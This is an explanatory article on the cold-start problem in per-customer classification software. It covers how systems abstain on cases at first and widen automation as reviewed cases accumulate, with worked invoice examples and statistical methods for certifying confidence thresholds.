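# Cold starts in per-customer machine learning: abstaining by default and widening automation as reviewed cases accumulate

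## What a new customer's model knows, and what abstaining does

Many businesses buy software that sorts their incoming work, for example by assigning invoices to accounts, sending support tickets to the right team or filing email. Suppliers often build such software around a per-customer model, which is a model fitted to one customer's cases, or a shared model with a layer or threshold fitted to them. The per-customer model learns from reviewed cases, whose correct answers a person has given or confirmed. A new customer has few or no reviewed cases, and the cold start is the period before it has enough to fit and test its model.

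A system can handle a cold start by abstaining, which means passing a case to a person instead of acting on it. A cautious supplier can have the system abstain on every case at first, then let it handle more cases itself as reviewed cases accumulate. The right pace is hard to judge because a new customer lacks the reviewed cases that would show whether the model is ready.

### Why one customer's right answer is another's error

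Accounting shows the difficulty most plainly. Every company keeps a chart of accounts, a list of categories for its income and spending, and companies tailor this list to their own needs. *TopoLedgerBERT* (Noels, Viaene and De Bie, 2024) gives the example of a company that books all its vehicle costs to one account for cars and trucks, while another keeps separate accounts for fuel, maintenance and insurance. The first company's code for a fuel receipt doesn't exist at the second. Tax law forces further splits. A US business can deduct office snacks in full but business meals only by half, so it needs to book them separately. Account names don't always make clear what belongs in an account, either. *Large-Scale Personalized Categorization of Financial Transactions* (Lesner, Ran and colleagues) describes a system for millions of small businesses, some of which invent their own categories,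 abbreviate the names or write them in foreign languages.

A document does not always contain enough information to determine its category. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (Ceccherini, Lawson and Salhan, 2026) examines 2,423 real invoices from seven clients of a UK accountancy firm, which professional accountants had sorted into 42 categories. Identical invoices can belong to either purchases or the director's loan account, depending on whether the director or the business paid and whether the purchase furthers the business. On the loan category, the researchers' model reached an F1 score of 0.53 from the invoice text, and 0.71 once they added a few words on what kind of business the client ran. (F1 combines the share of the model's picks that are right with the share of true cases that it finds; 1 is perfect.) The added description still did not show who had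 paid.

The right label can also depend on the user in email. In *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail*, Chang, Yih and McCann examined messages that one user reasonably wants and another reasonably treats as spam. They found that even an optimal filter does poorly on such mail unless it takes the user's preferences into account. More data from other people would not help much with these messages, since there is no common answer to learn.

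So the customer's own cases matter, and at first there are hardly any. A new customer may bring years of old ledgers, but these help only where the old codes and rules still apply. Cases are also spread unevenly across categories. In the data of Ceccherini and colleagues, the largest category held 705 invoices, and only 14 of the 42 categories held more than 20. Their experiments used only the 12 largest categories. The other 30 held 255 invoices in total, an average of eight or nine each, even with all seven clients combined. Collecting more cases can take a while. Winn's *Learning as emails arrive* describes a classifier, later part of Office 365, that predicted which emails a user would answer. Its average precision over ten users came close to a stable value only after about 400 to 500 emails, which for some users would take weeks or months.

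### A predictor and a rule for when to act

To abstain on some cases and act on others, a system needs a rule. The standard formulation is the selective classifier, which Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, brought to modern neural networks. It joins a predictor to a rule for when to act:

- if s(x) ≥ τ, the system acts on the prediction f(x);
- if s(x) < τ, the system abstains.

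Here x is a case, f(x) is the model's answer, and s(x) is a confidence score, often just the highest probability that the model gives to any answer. The threshold τ is the score above which the system acts and below which it abstains. Two quantities then describe how the system performs, where y stands for the correct answer:

- coverage = P(s(x) ≥ τ), the share of all cases that the system handles without a person;
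- selective risk = P(f(x) ≠ y, given s(x) ≥ τ), the error rate among the cases that the system handles itself.

On a finite set of reviewed cases, coverage and selective risk are both simple fractions, and *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) computes them that way. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if doubtful cases get the lowest scores, also lowers selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at every level of coverage. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) treats the rule as a filter on a fixed model's predictions, so a supplier can widen or narrow automation by changing the threshold, without retraining the model.

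The customer has to say how much error it will tolerate. Its error budget is the highest selective risk it accepts. (An older approach puts a price on each error and each abstention instead, though Geifman and El-Yaniv thought such prices hard to state in many applications.)

The example from here on is an invented customer that sends 500 invoices a month, each needing one of 40 account codes. The model is right on 85% of them, and the customer's error budget is 2%. Suppose the risk-coverage curve is as follows.

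| Coverage | Selective risk | Invoices the model codes each month | Wrong codes among them | Invoices left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5% | 150 | 0.75 | 350 |
| 60% | 2% | 300 | 6 | 200 |
| 80% | 6% | 400 | 24 | 100 |
| 100% | 15% | 500 | 75 | 0 |

The best threshold for this customer gives 60% coverage. A model that is wrong on 15% of invoices can therefore automate more than half of the work within a 2% error budget.

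As coverage widens, the error rate on the added invoices rises faster than the average error rate. Going from 60% to 80% coverage adds 100 invoices and 18 errors, an error rate of 18%. On the last 100 invoices, the model is wrong about half the time. A supplier who sees an average error rate of 2% and widens coverage slightly is adding invoices with a much higher error rate than 2%.

The quality of the curve depends on how well the score ranks the cases. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with a perfect ranking, which would place every correct answer above every wrong one. With a perfect ranking, the invented customer could automate 85% of its invoices without error. Rabanser and Papernot also find that the usual ways of recalibrating confidence scores do little to close the gap between real systems and a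 perfect ranking, because rescaling the scores rarely changes their order.

A supplier's quoted error rate is worth checking, because it may count errors as a share of all cases or only of the accepted ones. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both selective risk and a "generalized risk", which is the number of accepted errors as a share of all cases, including those sent to a radiologist. The invented customer's 60% threshold has a generalized risk of 1.2%, because the six wrong codes are divided by all 500 invoices rather than the 300 accepted. A 2% limit on generalized risk would therefore allow a threshold that exceeds the customer's error budget.

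### Too few cases to train on, and too few to test with

The customer does not have this table on the first day. The curve is specific to one model and one customer's invoices, so drawing it requires reviewed invoices from that customer. Scarce data therefore makes it hard to choose the threshold as well.

With few reviewed cases, a supplier can mistake an unsafe threshold for a safe one, or the reverse. Suppose people have coded 50 invoices and the supplier compares the model's answers with theirs. The threshold for 80% coverage would accept about 40 of the 50. Its true selective risk is 6%, three times the budget, but there is roughly an 8% chance that all 40 answers are right. The threshold for 60% coverage would accept about 30. Its true risk is within the budget, but there is a 45% chance of at least one error among the 30, and a single error puts the observed rate above 3%.

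A new customer may have too few cases to train its model, so the model has not learned how the customer works. It may also have too few cases to test the model, so nobody can tell whether the model has learned this. The customer may have enough cases for one purpose before it has enough for the other.

To measure how much data a model needs from a new client, Ceccherini and colleagues trained on all clients but one, then gradually added the missing client's invoices. Their smaller model needed about 100 of these invoices, on average, to reach an F1 of 0.9, while a larger one needed 174. The invented customer would send 100 invoices in about six days. That is encouraging, but the result comes from one firm and covers only the 12 best-filled categories. An F1 of 0.9 also doesn't show whether any threshold would keep selective risk under 2%.

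*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) isolates the effect of the testing shortage by keeping the model fixed and increasing only the number of test cases. The model was an image classifier that was right on about 93% of its test images, and Gogulapati looked for thresholds that he could certify at a 5% limit. Certification is a statistical test showing, at a stated confidence (95% in his case), that a threshold keeps selective risk within the error budget. With 250 labelled images he could certify a threshold that covered about 71% of the test images, with 500 about 81%, and with 1,000 about 85%. All of that gain came from better knowledge of the same model. With two weaker confidence scores he could not certify any threshold from 250 images, and under his procedure the system then accepts no cases. This was one training run on one set of images, and the three samples overlapped, so the percentages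 will not carry over to invoices. The mechanism should carry over, because a small sample leaves a wide margin of doubt around the measured error rate, and a careful supplier has to assume the high end of that margin.

A better model still needs testing. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) reports on Jev, a ready-made model used in place of classifiers that earlier researchers had trained for each task. When Jev answered every item, it did worse than the earlier method on 6 of 13 test sets. On three of those six, it caught up in most trials by answering only the items it was confident about, which were still 41% to 87% of the total. But the researchers had to choose each confidence threshold using labelled items from the same test set, and on the other three sets no threshold qualified.

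As a first indication of how many test cases are enough, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives 99 as the number of positive cases needed to measure a recall of 90% to within five percentage points. That margin is far too wide for a budget of 2%.

If the supplier tests on other customers' cases instead, the results may not hold for the new customer. In Winn's account, when the email classifier went to trial users, its probabilities were correct on average but too high for some users and too low for others. The developers traced this to mistaken labels, which biased the predictions differently for people with a lot of clutter and people with little, and corrected it. Until then, the model would have passed a test on all users pooled, even though it was wrong about many of them. Predictions also got worse when trial users changed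 projects or teams. This is an example of drift, a change in the customer's cases or rules that makes past accuracy a poor guide to future accuracy.

Training and testing also draw on the same small set of reviewed invoices. A model tends to do better on invoices it has trained on than on new ones, so a fair test needs invoices left out of training. A supplier with 500 reviewed invoices after the first month has to decide how to divide them between the two.

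### Why abstaining is a natural default, and what it costs

Before the software arrived, a person coded each invoice, so a system that abstains on everything leaves the customer no worse off, apart from the cost of the software. The absence of errors at this stage is not evidence that the model is safe. Gogulapati treats the error rate of a system that accepts nothing as undefined, not zero.

Each abstention also yields a label, because the person who codes the invoice supplies the correct answer. Suppliers can learn more during this period by running the model in shadow mode, where it answers every case but its answers are used only for comparison with a person's. A month of shadow mode gives the invented customer 500 comparisons, covering both easy and hard invoices, which can be used to draw a first rough version of the curve in the table.

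The supply of labels shrinks once the model starts to act. At 60% coverage, people see only the 200 invoices a month with the lowest model scores. The model would have got 69 of these wrong, or about a third, while its error rate on the 300 it handles is 2%. This is called one-sided feedback, because people supply the correct answer only when the system abstains. The usual remedy is an audit sample, a random selection of automated cases that a person also reviews.

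Abstaining has drawbacks that recur every month. If coding an invoice takes three minutes (another invented figure), full abstention leaves the customer with 25 hours of work a month, against 10 hours at 60% coverage. Invoices wait until someone is free to look at them, and reviewers have less time for hard codes because they are confirming easy ones. If the supplier never widens coverage, the system saves the customer no work. These drawbacks are easier to overlook than a wrong code in the ledger, since no single late or needless review looks like a mistake.

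Suppliers and researchers disagree about when coverage should begin to grow. The strictest would have the system abstain until a threshold can be certified from the customer's own reviewed cases. Others would start each new customer with what a model has learned from earlier customers, so that the new customer needs fewer reviewed cases. A third group would widen automation early, letting the system act wherever the expected cost of a mistake is lower than the cost of a review. Still others would let a responsible person decide when to enlarge the automated scope (the kinds of case and action the system may handle alone), one task at a time.

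## Abstain until the customer's own cases prove a threshold safe

The first argument for the strictest view, full abstention until certification, is that the error budget limits the errors in each firm's own ledger. A supplier that holds the average error rate across a hundred firms at 2% can still leave one of them at 10%. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that runs its own medical question-answering model under a contract that allows at most 5% of the released answers to fail an automatic check. The hospital is not allowed to pool its records with other hospitals, and it cannot wait for a quarterly average, because an early cluster of failures is already a breach.

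Evidence from outside the customer's own cases can also mislead. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested six language models on tasks such as extracting names from text and answering factual questions. When a threshold certified on one dataset was applied to another where the model's average error exceeded the target, selective risk also exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. The models' confidence was no better a guide, averaging between 74% and 97% while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80% depending on the dataset.

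Waiting also costs little at first, since people simply go on coding invoices as before.

### A learner that acts only when it is certain

The purest form of this view is a model from learning theory called KWIK ("knows what it knows"), proposed by Li, Littman and Walsh. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) sets out its rules. Cases arrive one at a time, in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. The learner either answers or abstains, and it sees the correct answer only when it abstains. It starts with a list of candidate rules, one of which is true. With high probability over the whole run, every answer it gives must be right (or, for numerical answers, within a set margin). The number of abstentions must also stay below a polynomial in the complexity of the list and the precision demanded.

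The simplest KWIK learner works by enumeration. It keeps every rule that fits the answers so far and acts only when all the remaining rules agree. Suppose a customer books equipment as an asset if the price reaches some limit, and as an expense otherwise. The true limit is $1,000, but the supplier knows only that it is $250, $500, $1,000 or $2,500.

| Invoice | What the remaining limits imply | What happens | Limits left |
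|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | All four: asset | The learner codes it as an asset | All four |
| $700 | $250 and $500: asset; $1,000 and $2,500: expense | The learner abstains, and a person answers "expense" | $1,000 and $2,500 |
| $600 | Both: expense | The learner codes it as an expense | $1,000 and $2,500 |
| $1,800 | $1,000: asset; $2,500: expense | The learner abstains, and a person answers "asset" | $1,000 |

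Each abstention rules out at least one candidate, so a list of N rules leads to at most N − 1 abstentions, or three here. The learner codes the first invoice without any reviewed cases, because all the candidate limits give the same result for it. So a strict standard of proof need not mean a long wait, provided the supplier can write a short list that certainly contains the customer's rule.

A learner that must be certain may have to abstain on almost every vendor in a long list. Suppose a customer has 1,000 vendors, and all but one belong to the same account (this adapts an example of Balsubramani's). A learner that always picks the common account makes one mistake and then knows the exception. A KWIK learner has to abstain on each new vendor until the exception turns up, which can take 999 abstentions.

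Permitting a few mistakes sharply reduces the number of abstentions. Balsubramani describes a relaxed version of enumeration for problems with two possible answers, in which the remaining rules vote and the learner acts if the losing side is small enough. With k permitted mistakes and N rules, it abstains at most (k + 1) × N^(1/(k+1)) times. For 1,000 rules, the limit is 63 abstentions with one permitted mistake and 30 with two. But this learner needs the correct answer after every case, including those it handles itself, so it saves no reviewing while it learns.

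Wrong labels do more damage, because enumeration never restores a rule it has discarded. Suppose the person who reviews the $700 invoice books it as an asset by mistake. The learner then discards the true limit of $1,000, along with $2,500. Both remaining limits make an $800 invoice an asset, so the learner miscodes it without abstaining. The error goes uncorrected because the learner receives correct answers only when it abstains.

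A better learner would not avoid this problem in general. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) considers a learner that sees a label after every case, where up to l labels may contradict the best rule on the list. It proves that for some finite lists, any learner that abstains only finitely often must make at least l mistakes. There is therefore no general guarantee of zero errors for a customer whose reviewers occasionally make mistakes.

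KWIK learners exist for some noisy problems. To learn how often a biased coin lands heads, a learner can abstain on a fixed number of tosses and then answer with the share of heads it has seen, though it still can't predict the next toss. A supplier can assess a threshold in the same way, by estimating how often the answers above it are wrong.

### Choosing a threshold from a fixed sample

Geifman and El-Yaniv called their version of this method "selection with guaranteed risk." It starts with a trained model and a sample of reviewed cases not used in training. The customer sets an error budget, a, and the largest chance, δ, it will accept that a certified threshold's true error rate exceeds that budget. The method then looks for a threshold it can certify with confidence 1 − δ, where the uncertainty comes from the random draw of cases in the sample.

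Kotte describes a procedure of this kind in detail. It tries thresholds in order, from the strictest to the most permissive. At each one it takes the n sample cases that the threshold would accept, computes their observed error rate r, and adds a margin for luck. The threshold passes if

r + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) ≤ a.

The scan stops at the first failure, and the system uses the last threshold that passed. Because the order is fixed in advance and one failure ends the scan, the procedure can run every test at the full level δ without raising the overall chance of a wrong certificate above δ. The supplier has to choose the starting threshold sensibly. A very strict one accepts so few cases that the margin alone exceeds a small budget, and the scan would end at once with nothing certified.

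Suppose the invented invoice customer starts at the 30% threshold, sets δ at 10%, and observes the true error rate of 0.5%. The margin then has to shrink to 1.5 percentage points, which takes about 6,700 accepted invoices. At 30% coverage, that requires about 22,000 invoices in total, or nearly four years' worth. Most of the wait comes from using Hoeffding's margin, which allows for errors as variable as a coin toss, although errors at a rate of 0.5% vary far less. With the empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the observed variance, the same threshold passes after about 800 accepted invoices, or a little over five months.

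Kotte compared the Hoeffding and Bernstein margins across 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error target. At his stricter targets, the Hoeffding margin certified 51 combinations and the Bernstein margin 72. A third test, which treats the evidence as a series of bets, certified 80. That is still only about one combination in nine, largely because many of the models were wrong far more often than the target allowed.

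Some methods that start from a fixed sample guarantee less than the strict view requires. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that accepts a model's label only if its uncertainty is unusually low compared with that of the model's known mistakes. On a set of hard mathematics problems with a 5% error target, 4.72% of the accepted labels were wrong, against 11.32% for a comparison method. But the proof controls the error rate averaged over many repetitions of the whole procedure. A supplier could meet that guarantee across its customers while some of their ledgers exceeded the error budget, and the strict view is meant to protect those customers.

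Selecting a threshold from a fixed sample also gives only one result on one date. A supplier that misses certification in June will want to test again in July, but repeating a test designed to be run once raises the chance of certifying an unsafe threshold.

### A running bet on every threshold

Conformal Selective Acting, a method by Khosravi and Huo, lets the supplier check the results after every case. They designed it for language models that an organisation runs itself and keeps training during use. A program called the verifier marks each answer right or wrong.

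The supplier first chooses a set of candidate thresholds (15 in most of the experiments) and opens an account for each one with a balance of 1. Each time a case arrives that a given threshold would accept, the system updates the balance E of that threshold's account:

new E = old E × (1 − λ(e − a)).

Here e is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and a is the error budget. The supplier is, in effect, betting that the threshold is safe, and λ is the size of the bet. The system must set λ before it receives e. With a 2% budget and a bet of 0.5, each right answer adds 1% to the balance and each wrong answer cuts it by 49%. This running balance is called an e-process.

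If the true error rate is exactly 2%, the expected gains and losses cancel, and above 2% the expected balance falls. By Ville's inequality, an account that starts at 1, can't go below zero, and has no expected growth has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. A balance of 100 is strong evidence that the threshold is within the budget. The bound covers the entire run, so checking the balance after each invoice does not weaken it.

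Any of the 15 accounts could produce a false certificate by chance, so Khosravi and Huo divide the permitted error among them. With δ at 10%, they allow each threshold a 1 in 300 chance of false certification and require its balance to reach 300. The chance of any false certificate across all 15 accounts is then at most 5%. Because balances grow by multiplication, reaching 300 takes only about two and a half times as long as reaching 10, which would be enough for a single threshold at the same δ.

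The system then acts at the most permissive threshold it has certified, or abstains on every case if it has certified none. The rule depends on stricter thresholds having lower error rates, so Khosravi and Huo first recalibrate the confidence score on held-out cases, about a fifth of each dataset in their main experiments. This requires more reviewed cases from a customer who has few. In the standard version, certificates never expire. For customers whose cases drift, Khosravi and Huo offer a version that cancels all certificates at set intervals and restarts the accounts, which they estimate takes roughly 100 to 400 cases each time.

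### What the experiments tested

Khosravi and Huo replayed eight sets of questions from fields such as medicine, law and finance, running each set ten times at each of six error budgets from 5% to 30%. They report that selective risk stayed within the budget in all 480 streams of cases. For their headline comparison, they chose one budget for each question set. Mean coverage at those budgets was about 53%, and five simpler methods that adjust or fix a threshold without such a test exceeded the budget every time.

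The record is less impressive without the easy streams. In 15 of the 48 combinations of question set and budget, the system released nothing, so it could not have exceeded the budget. In another 15, the budget was looser than the model's average error rate, so a system that answered everything would have met it by the end. Only the remaining 18 required the method to pick out a safe subset. The headline budgets ranged from 5% to 25%, far looser than the invoice customer's 2%. At 5%, the system released answers for only one of the eight question sets, a set of school mathematics problems on which the model was already wrong just 5% of the time.

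The streams were also unusually long. Each one repeated the same questions in 30 shuffled passes, so a set of 565 questions became a stream of almost 17,000 cases. A right answer that recurs 30 times adds to the balance 30 times, although the supplier learns little from it after the first. A new customer with 500 invoices a month would take nearly three years to produce 17,000 cases.

Another difficulty is how early the protection begins. Khosravi and Huo prove that selective risk stays below the budget plus an allowance that shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of released answers. They don't specify the constants in the allowance, but if the main constant were 1, the allowance would be about 20 percentage points after 100 released answers and still about 2 points after 10,000. In the experiments, they did not count violations among the first 500 released answers. They argued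 for the method because a hospital can't average away an early cluster of failures, yet the proven guarantee is weakest at that stage. In a check on one medical question set with a budget of 20%, they shortened the uncounted period to 100 answers and still saw no violations, which offers some reassurance.

The five live runs came closer to real use. Khosravi and Huo generated 10,300 answers in total from four base models, retraining each model between batches of 100 questions. They then extended the streams by reshuffling them and ran 20 replications of each. At the headline budgets, which ranged from 15% to 40%, they reported no violations and coverage of at least 52% in every run. In one medical run, however, the 30% budget exceeded the model's average error of 28.5%. The violation counts are also hard to compare across runs. In the mathematics run, the error rate among released answers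 peaked at 57.7% against a budget of 40%, but the count stayed at zero because it included only errors beyond the budget plus the allowance.

Khosravi and Huo also arranged questions in difficult orders, such as easy ones before hard ones. Across 16 such arrangements the method again had no violations, but in 9 of them it released nothing at all. This contradicts the claim in their abstract that the method avoids both violations and total refusal in every setting. Refusal may often have been the right outcome, since 8 of the 16 arrangements paired medical exam questions with budgets of 5% or 10%, and the method had released nothing for those pairings in the ordinary replays either. A supplier should still expect a safe system of this kind to release nothing in some cases.

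For invoices, the larger obstacle is verification. The method needs a label for every case, whether the system acts or abstains. In the experiments, a program compared the answer with a known solution in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. A new invoice has no known correct account code to compare against, so a person has to verify it. Before the first certificate this adds no work, because people are already coding every invoice. Afterwards, a person would still have to review every automated invoice, so the automation would save no work.

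A variant of the method checks a random fraction of cases and gives each checked case more weight. In theory, it keeps the full guarantee but delays certification in proportion, so certification takes ten times as long when one case in ten is checked. The delays matched this prediction in a test on mathematics problems with a 40% budget, where the first certificate took about 70 cases with full checking and 705 with one case in ten. But violations rose from 1 run in 20 with full checking to 6 in 20 when a tenth or a fifth of cases were checked, even though average selective risk at the end was within the budget. Labels from abstentions alone can't replace these checks, because of one-sided feedback.

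### How long the invoice customer would wait

Khosravi and Huo prove an upper bound on the average number of cases that certification takes:

4 × (ln(1/δ′) + 1) / η².

Here δ′ is the chance of false certification allotted to each threshold, 1 in 300 as above, and η is the mean margin per case, which is coverage multiplied by the gap between the error budget and the true selective risk. At the invoice customer's 30% threshold, the gap is 1.5 percentage points, so η is 0.3 × 0.015 = 0.0045. The bound is then about 1.3 million invoices, which would take this customer more than two centuries to send.

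The bound greatly overstates how much evidence the customer needs. Its proof assumes a tiny fixed bet (0.00225 here) and that any case could change the balance as much as an error would. In this example, 70% of invoices fall below the threshold and don't change the balance, and almost all the rest are answered correctly, which changes it only slightly.

The method is partly responsible, because the rule it uses in practice also bets too little when the budget is small. That rule sets λ to the observed margin divided by (1 − a)², which gives about 0.016 for this threshold, although the rule's cap is 0.51. The table shows the effect of bet size. Except in the first row, the figures are rough averages, calculated by dividing the log growth the account needs by its average log growth per accepted invoice.

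| Basis of the estimate | Accepted invoices | All invoices | Time at 500 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khosravi and Huo's upper bound | 400,000 | 1.3 million | Over 200 years |
| Their betting rule (λ about 0.016) | 24,000 | 81,000 | Nearly 14 years |
| The largest bet under their cap (λ = 0.51) | 860 | 2,900 | About 6 months |
| The best possible bet (λ about 0.77) | 700 | 2,300 | Under 5 months |

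Khosravi and Huo show that their method is rate-optimal, meaning that the wait grows with the margin and the confidence level in the way that any valid method's must. Their proof leaves out constant factors, however, and with a 2% budget those factors make the difference between a wait of five months and one of 14 years. A supplier can correct this without losing the guarantee by changing the bet, because Ville's inequality holds for any bet between 0 and 1/(1 − a) that the system fixes before it sees the answer.

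With a sensible bet, then, this customer spends about five months at full abstention under the strict view. Acting at the 30% threshold from the first day would have saved 7.5 hours of coding a month, so waiting adds about 35 hours of coding in total. That seems a modest amount of extra work in exchange for proof, at least for this first step.

Later steps take longer because the margin narrows as coverage grows. A threshold with a true selective risk of 1.5% would need about 8,200 accepted invoices even with the best bet. Collecting them would take roughly two to four and a half years, depending on where its coverage lay between 30% and 60%. The 60% threshold is the best one for this customer, but its selective risk equals the budget. With no margin, it could pass only by luck, which the method is built to make unlikely. A strict supplier will therefore always stop somewhat short of the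 coverage the budget allows.

Reviewers' mistakes also narrow the margin. Suppose reviewers miscode 1% of invoices, independently of the model. At the 30% threshold, the model would then appear to be wrong about 1.5% of the time instead of 0.5%, and certification would take four and a half years instead of five months. If reviewers miscoded 1.5% of invoices, the apparent error rate would reach the 2% budget and the threshold could not be certified. When Khosravi and Huo flipped 20% of the verifier's verdicts at random, coverage fell from 60% to 35% and selective risk stayed within the budget. However, their budget was 30%, which left far more room for noise than 2% does.

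### Cases that people must always handle

Even with unlimited evidence, this customer could never automate everything. Let m be the model's average error rate over all cases, a the error budget, and c the coverage. The errors among all cases come partly from those the system handles, where the error rate may be at most a, and partly from those it passes on, where the error rate cannot exceed 100%. Therefore

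m ≤ c × a + (1 − c) × 1,

and rearranging gives

1 − c ≥ (m − a) / (1 − a).

The right-hand side is the abstention floor, the smallest share of cases that any system within the budget must pass to people. For the invoice customer, it is (0.15 − 0.02) / 0.98, or about 13%, so people must handle at least 67 invoices a month. The derivation doesn't depend on how the supplier picks its threshold or how many cases people have reviewed. The same floor therefore applies whether the supplier widens automation early or waits for proof, unless the model improves.

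Kotte recommends calculating the floor on abstention before trying to certify a threshold, since the calculation needs only an estimate of the average error rate. In one of his tasks, finding names in news text, a large model was wrong 24% of the time and a small one 42%. With a 10% error budget, the large model had to abstain on at least 15.6% of cases and the small one on at least 35.6%. On a set of open factual questions, the models averaged 80% error, which put the floor at 78%. The estimate is uncertain when few cases have been reviewed. After one month of shadow mode, with 500 reviewed invoices and 15% of the model's codes wrong, the invoice customer could be 95% confident only that its floor was at least about 8%.

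A system reaches the floor only if it ranks its answers perfectly. The invoice customer's best threshold abstains on 40% of invoices, 27 percentage points above the floor. When each answer is either right or wrong, as with account codes, all of that difference comes from imperfect ranking. More reviewed cases would help the supplier find the best threshold for its current score, but the difference would remain until the score or the model improved. Kotte tried to improve the ranking by combining several confidence scores into one. The combined score ranked answers slightly better but did not lead to any more certified thresholds.

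## Start from what other customers have taught

Data from a supplier's earlier customers can improve a new customer's model before that customer sends its first invoice. Two firms may book a fuel receipt to different accounts, but the words on it mean the same thing to both, and a model can learn their meaning from any customer's invoices. Teaching the model those words again for each customer uses up reviewed cases that could have taught it what is unusual about that customer.

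When Ceccherini and colleagues left one client out of training, a simple rule that gives each vendor its most common code did badly on that client, which bought from other suppliers. The rule had worked well on familiar clients. Language models trained on the other clients' invoices did much better on the omitted client, because descriptions of goods mean much the same from one client to the next. Learning from other clients was easier here than it often would be, since one accountancy firm served all seven and sorted their invoices into the same categories.

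### A shared model with a correction for each user

Google's Priority Inbox, a Gmail feature from 2010, ranks email by how likely the user is to act on it. Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, in *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, describe a model that adds two scores:

score = Σ fᵢgᵢ + Σ fᵢwᵢ, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

Here p is the probability that the user acts on the email, and each fᵢ is a feature of the email, such as the share of the sender's mail that the user reads. The weights gᵢ come from all users' mail. The weights wᵢ are specific to one user and represent only how that user differs from the shared model.

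Suppose an email has a shared score of 1, which gives a probability of 73%. A new user has no corrections yet, so this prediction stands. A user who keeps ignoring such mail might build up corrections of −2, lowering the total to −1 and the probability to 27%. Personal weights change faster while the user is new, and a manual correction changes them more than a guess based on what the user opened.

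Aberdeen and colleagues tested the design on 160,000 emails that users had marked as important or unimportant. The shared model alone was wrong on 45% of them. Adding personal weights cut the error rate to 38%, and adding personal thresholds cut it to 31%. All three rates overstate the error on ordinary mail, because people mostly mark emails that the system got wrong.

Half of the improvement came from the thresholds. Users differed widely in how much mail they wanted flagged, and the researchers could not infer this from what users did with their mail. The system therefore adjusted a user's threshold when that user's marks were consistently in the same direction. A supplier of invoice software should likewise expect the model to carry over to new customers better than the threshold does.

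### A prior that learns how much users differ

In Priority Inbox, engineers chose how fast the personal weights should move. The email classifier that Winn describes learns from data how far each weight is likely to differ between users. It assumes that each user's weight w comes from a bell curve that the whole community shares:

w ~ Normal(m, s²),

where m is the average weight across users and s is the typical distance of a user from that average. The curve serves as the new user's prior, which is what the model assumes before it has seen any of that user's mail. Each email that the user answers or ignores then updates it.

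The model adapts fastest where s is large. Users tend to answer emails that name them first on the "To" line. If nearly all users do this, s is small and a few exceptions hardly change the weight. Users differ more in how they treat emails they send to themselves, which some may use as reminders, so a new user's own behaviour soon outweighs the average for those emails.

Winn learned the prior from five users and tested it on five others, then swapped the groups. Average precision, which is higher when the emails that users answered rank near the top, was 41.8% before the model had seen any of a user's mail and 43.2% after 500 emails. Without the prior, the same model took 400 to 500 emails to settle. Winn declares the cold start solved, which seems fair for prediction, though the test covered only ten users.

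In the production system, the developers had enough users to learn the curves once and then keep them fixed. After that, each user's model ran separately. A new user could benefit from the community without adding any mail to the shared pool.

### One model for every customer

Zendesk, which sells customer-support software, chose a single model for all its customers in Answer Bot, which replies to support questions by suggesting help articles. In his slides, Zendesk data scientist Chris Hausler recounts that the team started with classic machine learning and then moved to a global deep-learning model. He credits that model with solving the cold start, since any customer could use it immediately. Lifehacker Australia reported that the team could draw on billions of support messages from almost 110,000 customers. Each customer has its own help articles, so the same model can give different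 customers different answers.

Immediate access did not bring equal results. Zendesk wrote that Answer Bot solved 25% of questions at Dollar Shave Club, a razor company, but helped with only a small percentage of the tickets that Zendesk's own support team received. These figures show that one customer's coverage is a poor forecast of another's, even with the same model, but they don't measure how often the bot was wrong.

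Intuit's accounting software, QuickBooks, has moved in the same direction. *Transaction Categorization with Relational Deep Learning in QuickBooks* (Dong, Jonnalagedda and colleagues, 2025) describes its first two systems. The first used only a company's own past transactions, so it had little to offer a new company. The second combined a shared model with a separate classifier for each company. Dong and colleagues object that so many classifiers are costly to maintain and can overfit, meaning that they learn quirks of a few cases. Combining the two models' outputs could also reduce accuracy.

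Dong and colleagues propose a single model called Rel-Cat. It codes a new transaction by predicting which category the transaction should link to in a network of companies, transactions and categories. An established company's past transactions are direct neighbours of the new one, so they shape the prediction. For a company without a history, the model relies on what similar businesses did. Because the model takes a company's habits as input, Intuit doesn't have to store a separate set of weights for each company. They report that Rel-Cat outperforms the existing production system.

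### A language model shown the customer's past cases

A pretrained language model can use a customer's history in a similar way. For each new case, a program searches the reviewed cases for similar ones and puts them in the prompt with their correct answers. A reviewed case can then help with the next prediction without retraining.

*FlyRoute* (2026) measures how much the examples improve accuracy. Its language model, Qwen3-8B, routed developer-support queries to one of four product areas. Without examples, it routed 72.6% of held-out queries correctly. That rose to 78.0% with a small starting set of examples and to 89.8% after the system had processed 7,211 past queries. Accuracy improved about as much over the first 500 of those queries as over the next 6,700.

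A few examples can also lower accuracy. On cloud-service queries, accuracy fell from 93.6% without examples to 82.3% with the starting set, and recovered once the system had processed 500 queries. On server hardware, accuracy rose from 37.4% to 69.1% with the starting set, then dropped to 64.6% after the first 500 queries. Average accuracy can therefore improve while accuracy on one kind of case gets worse, and a supplier who relies on the average to decide when to widen automation would miss the decline.

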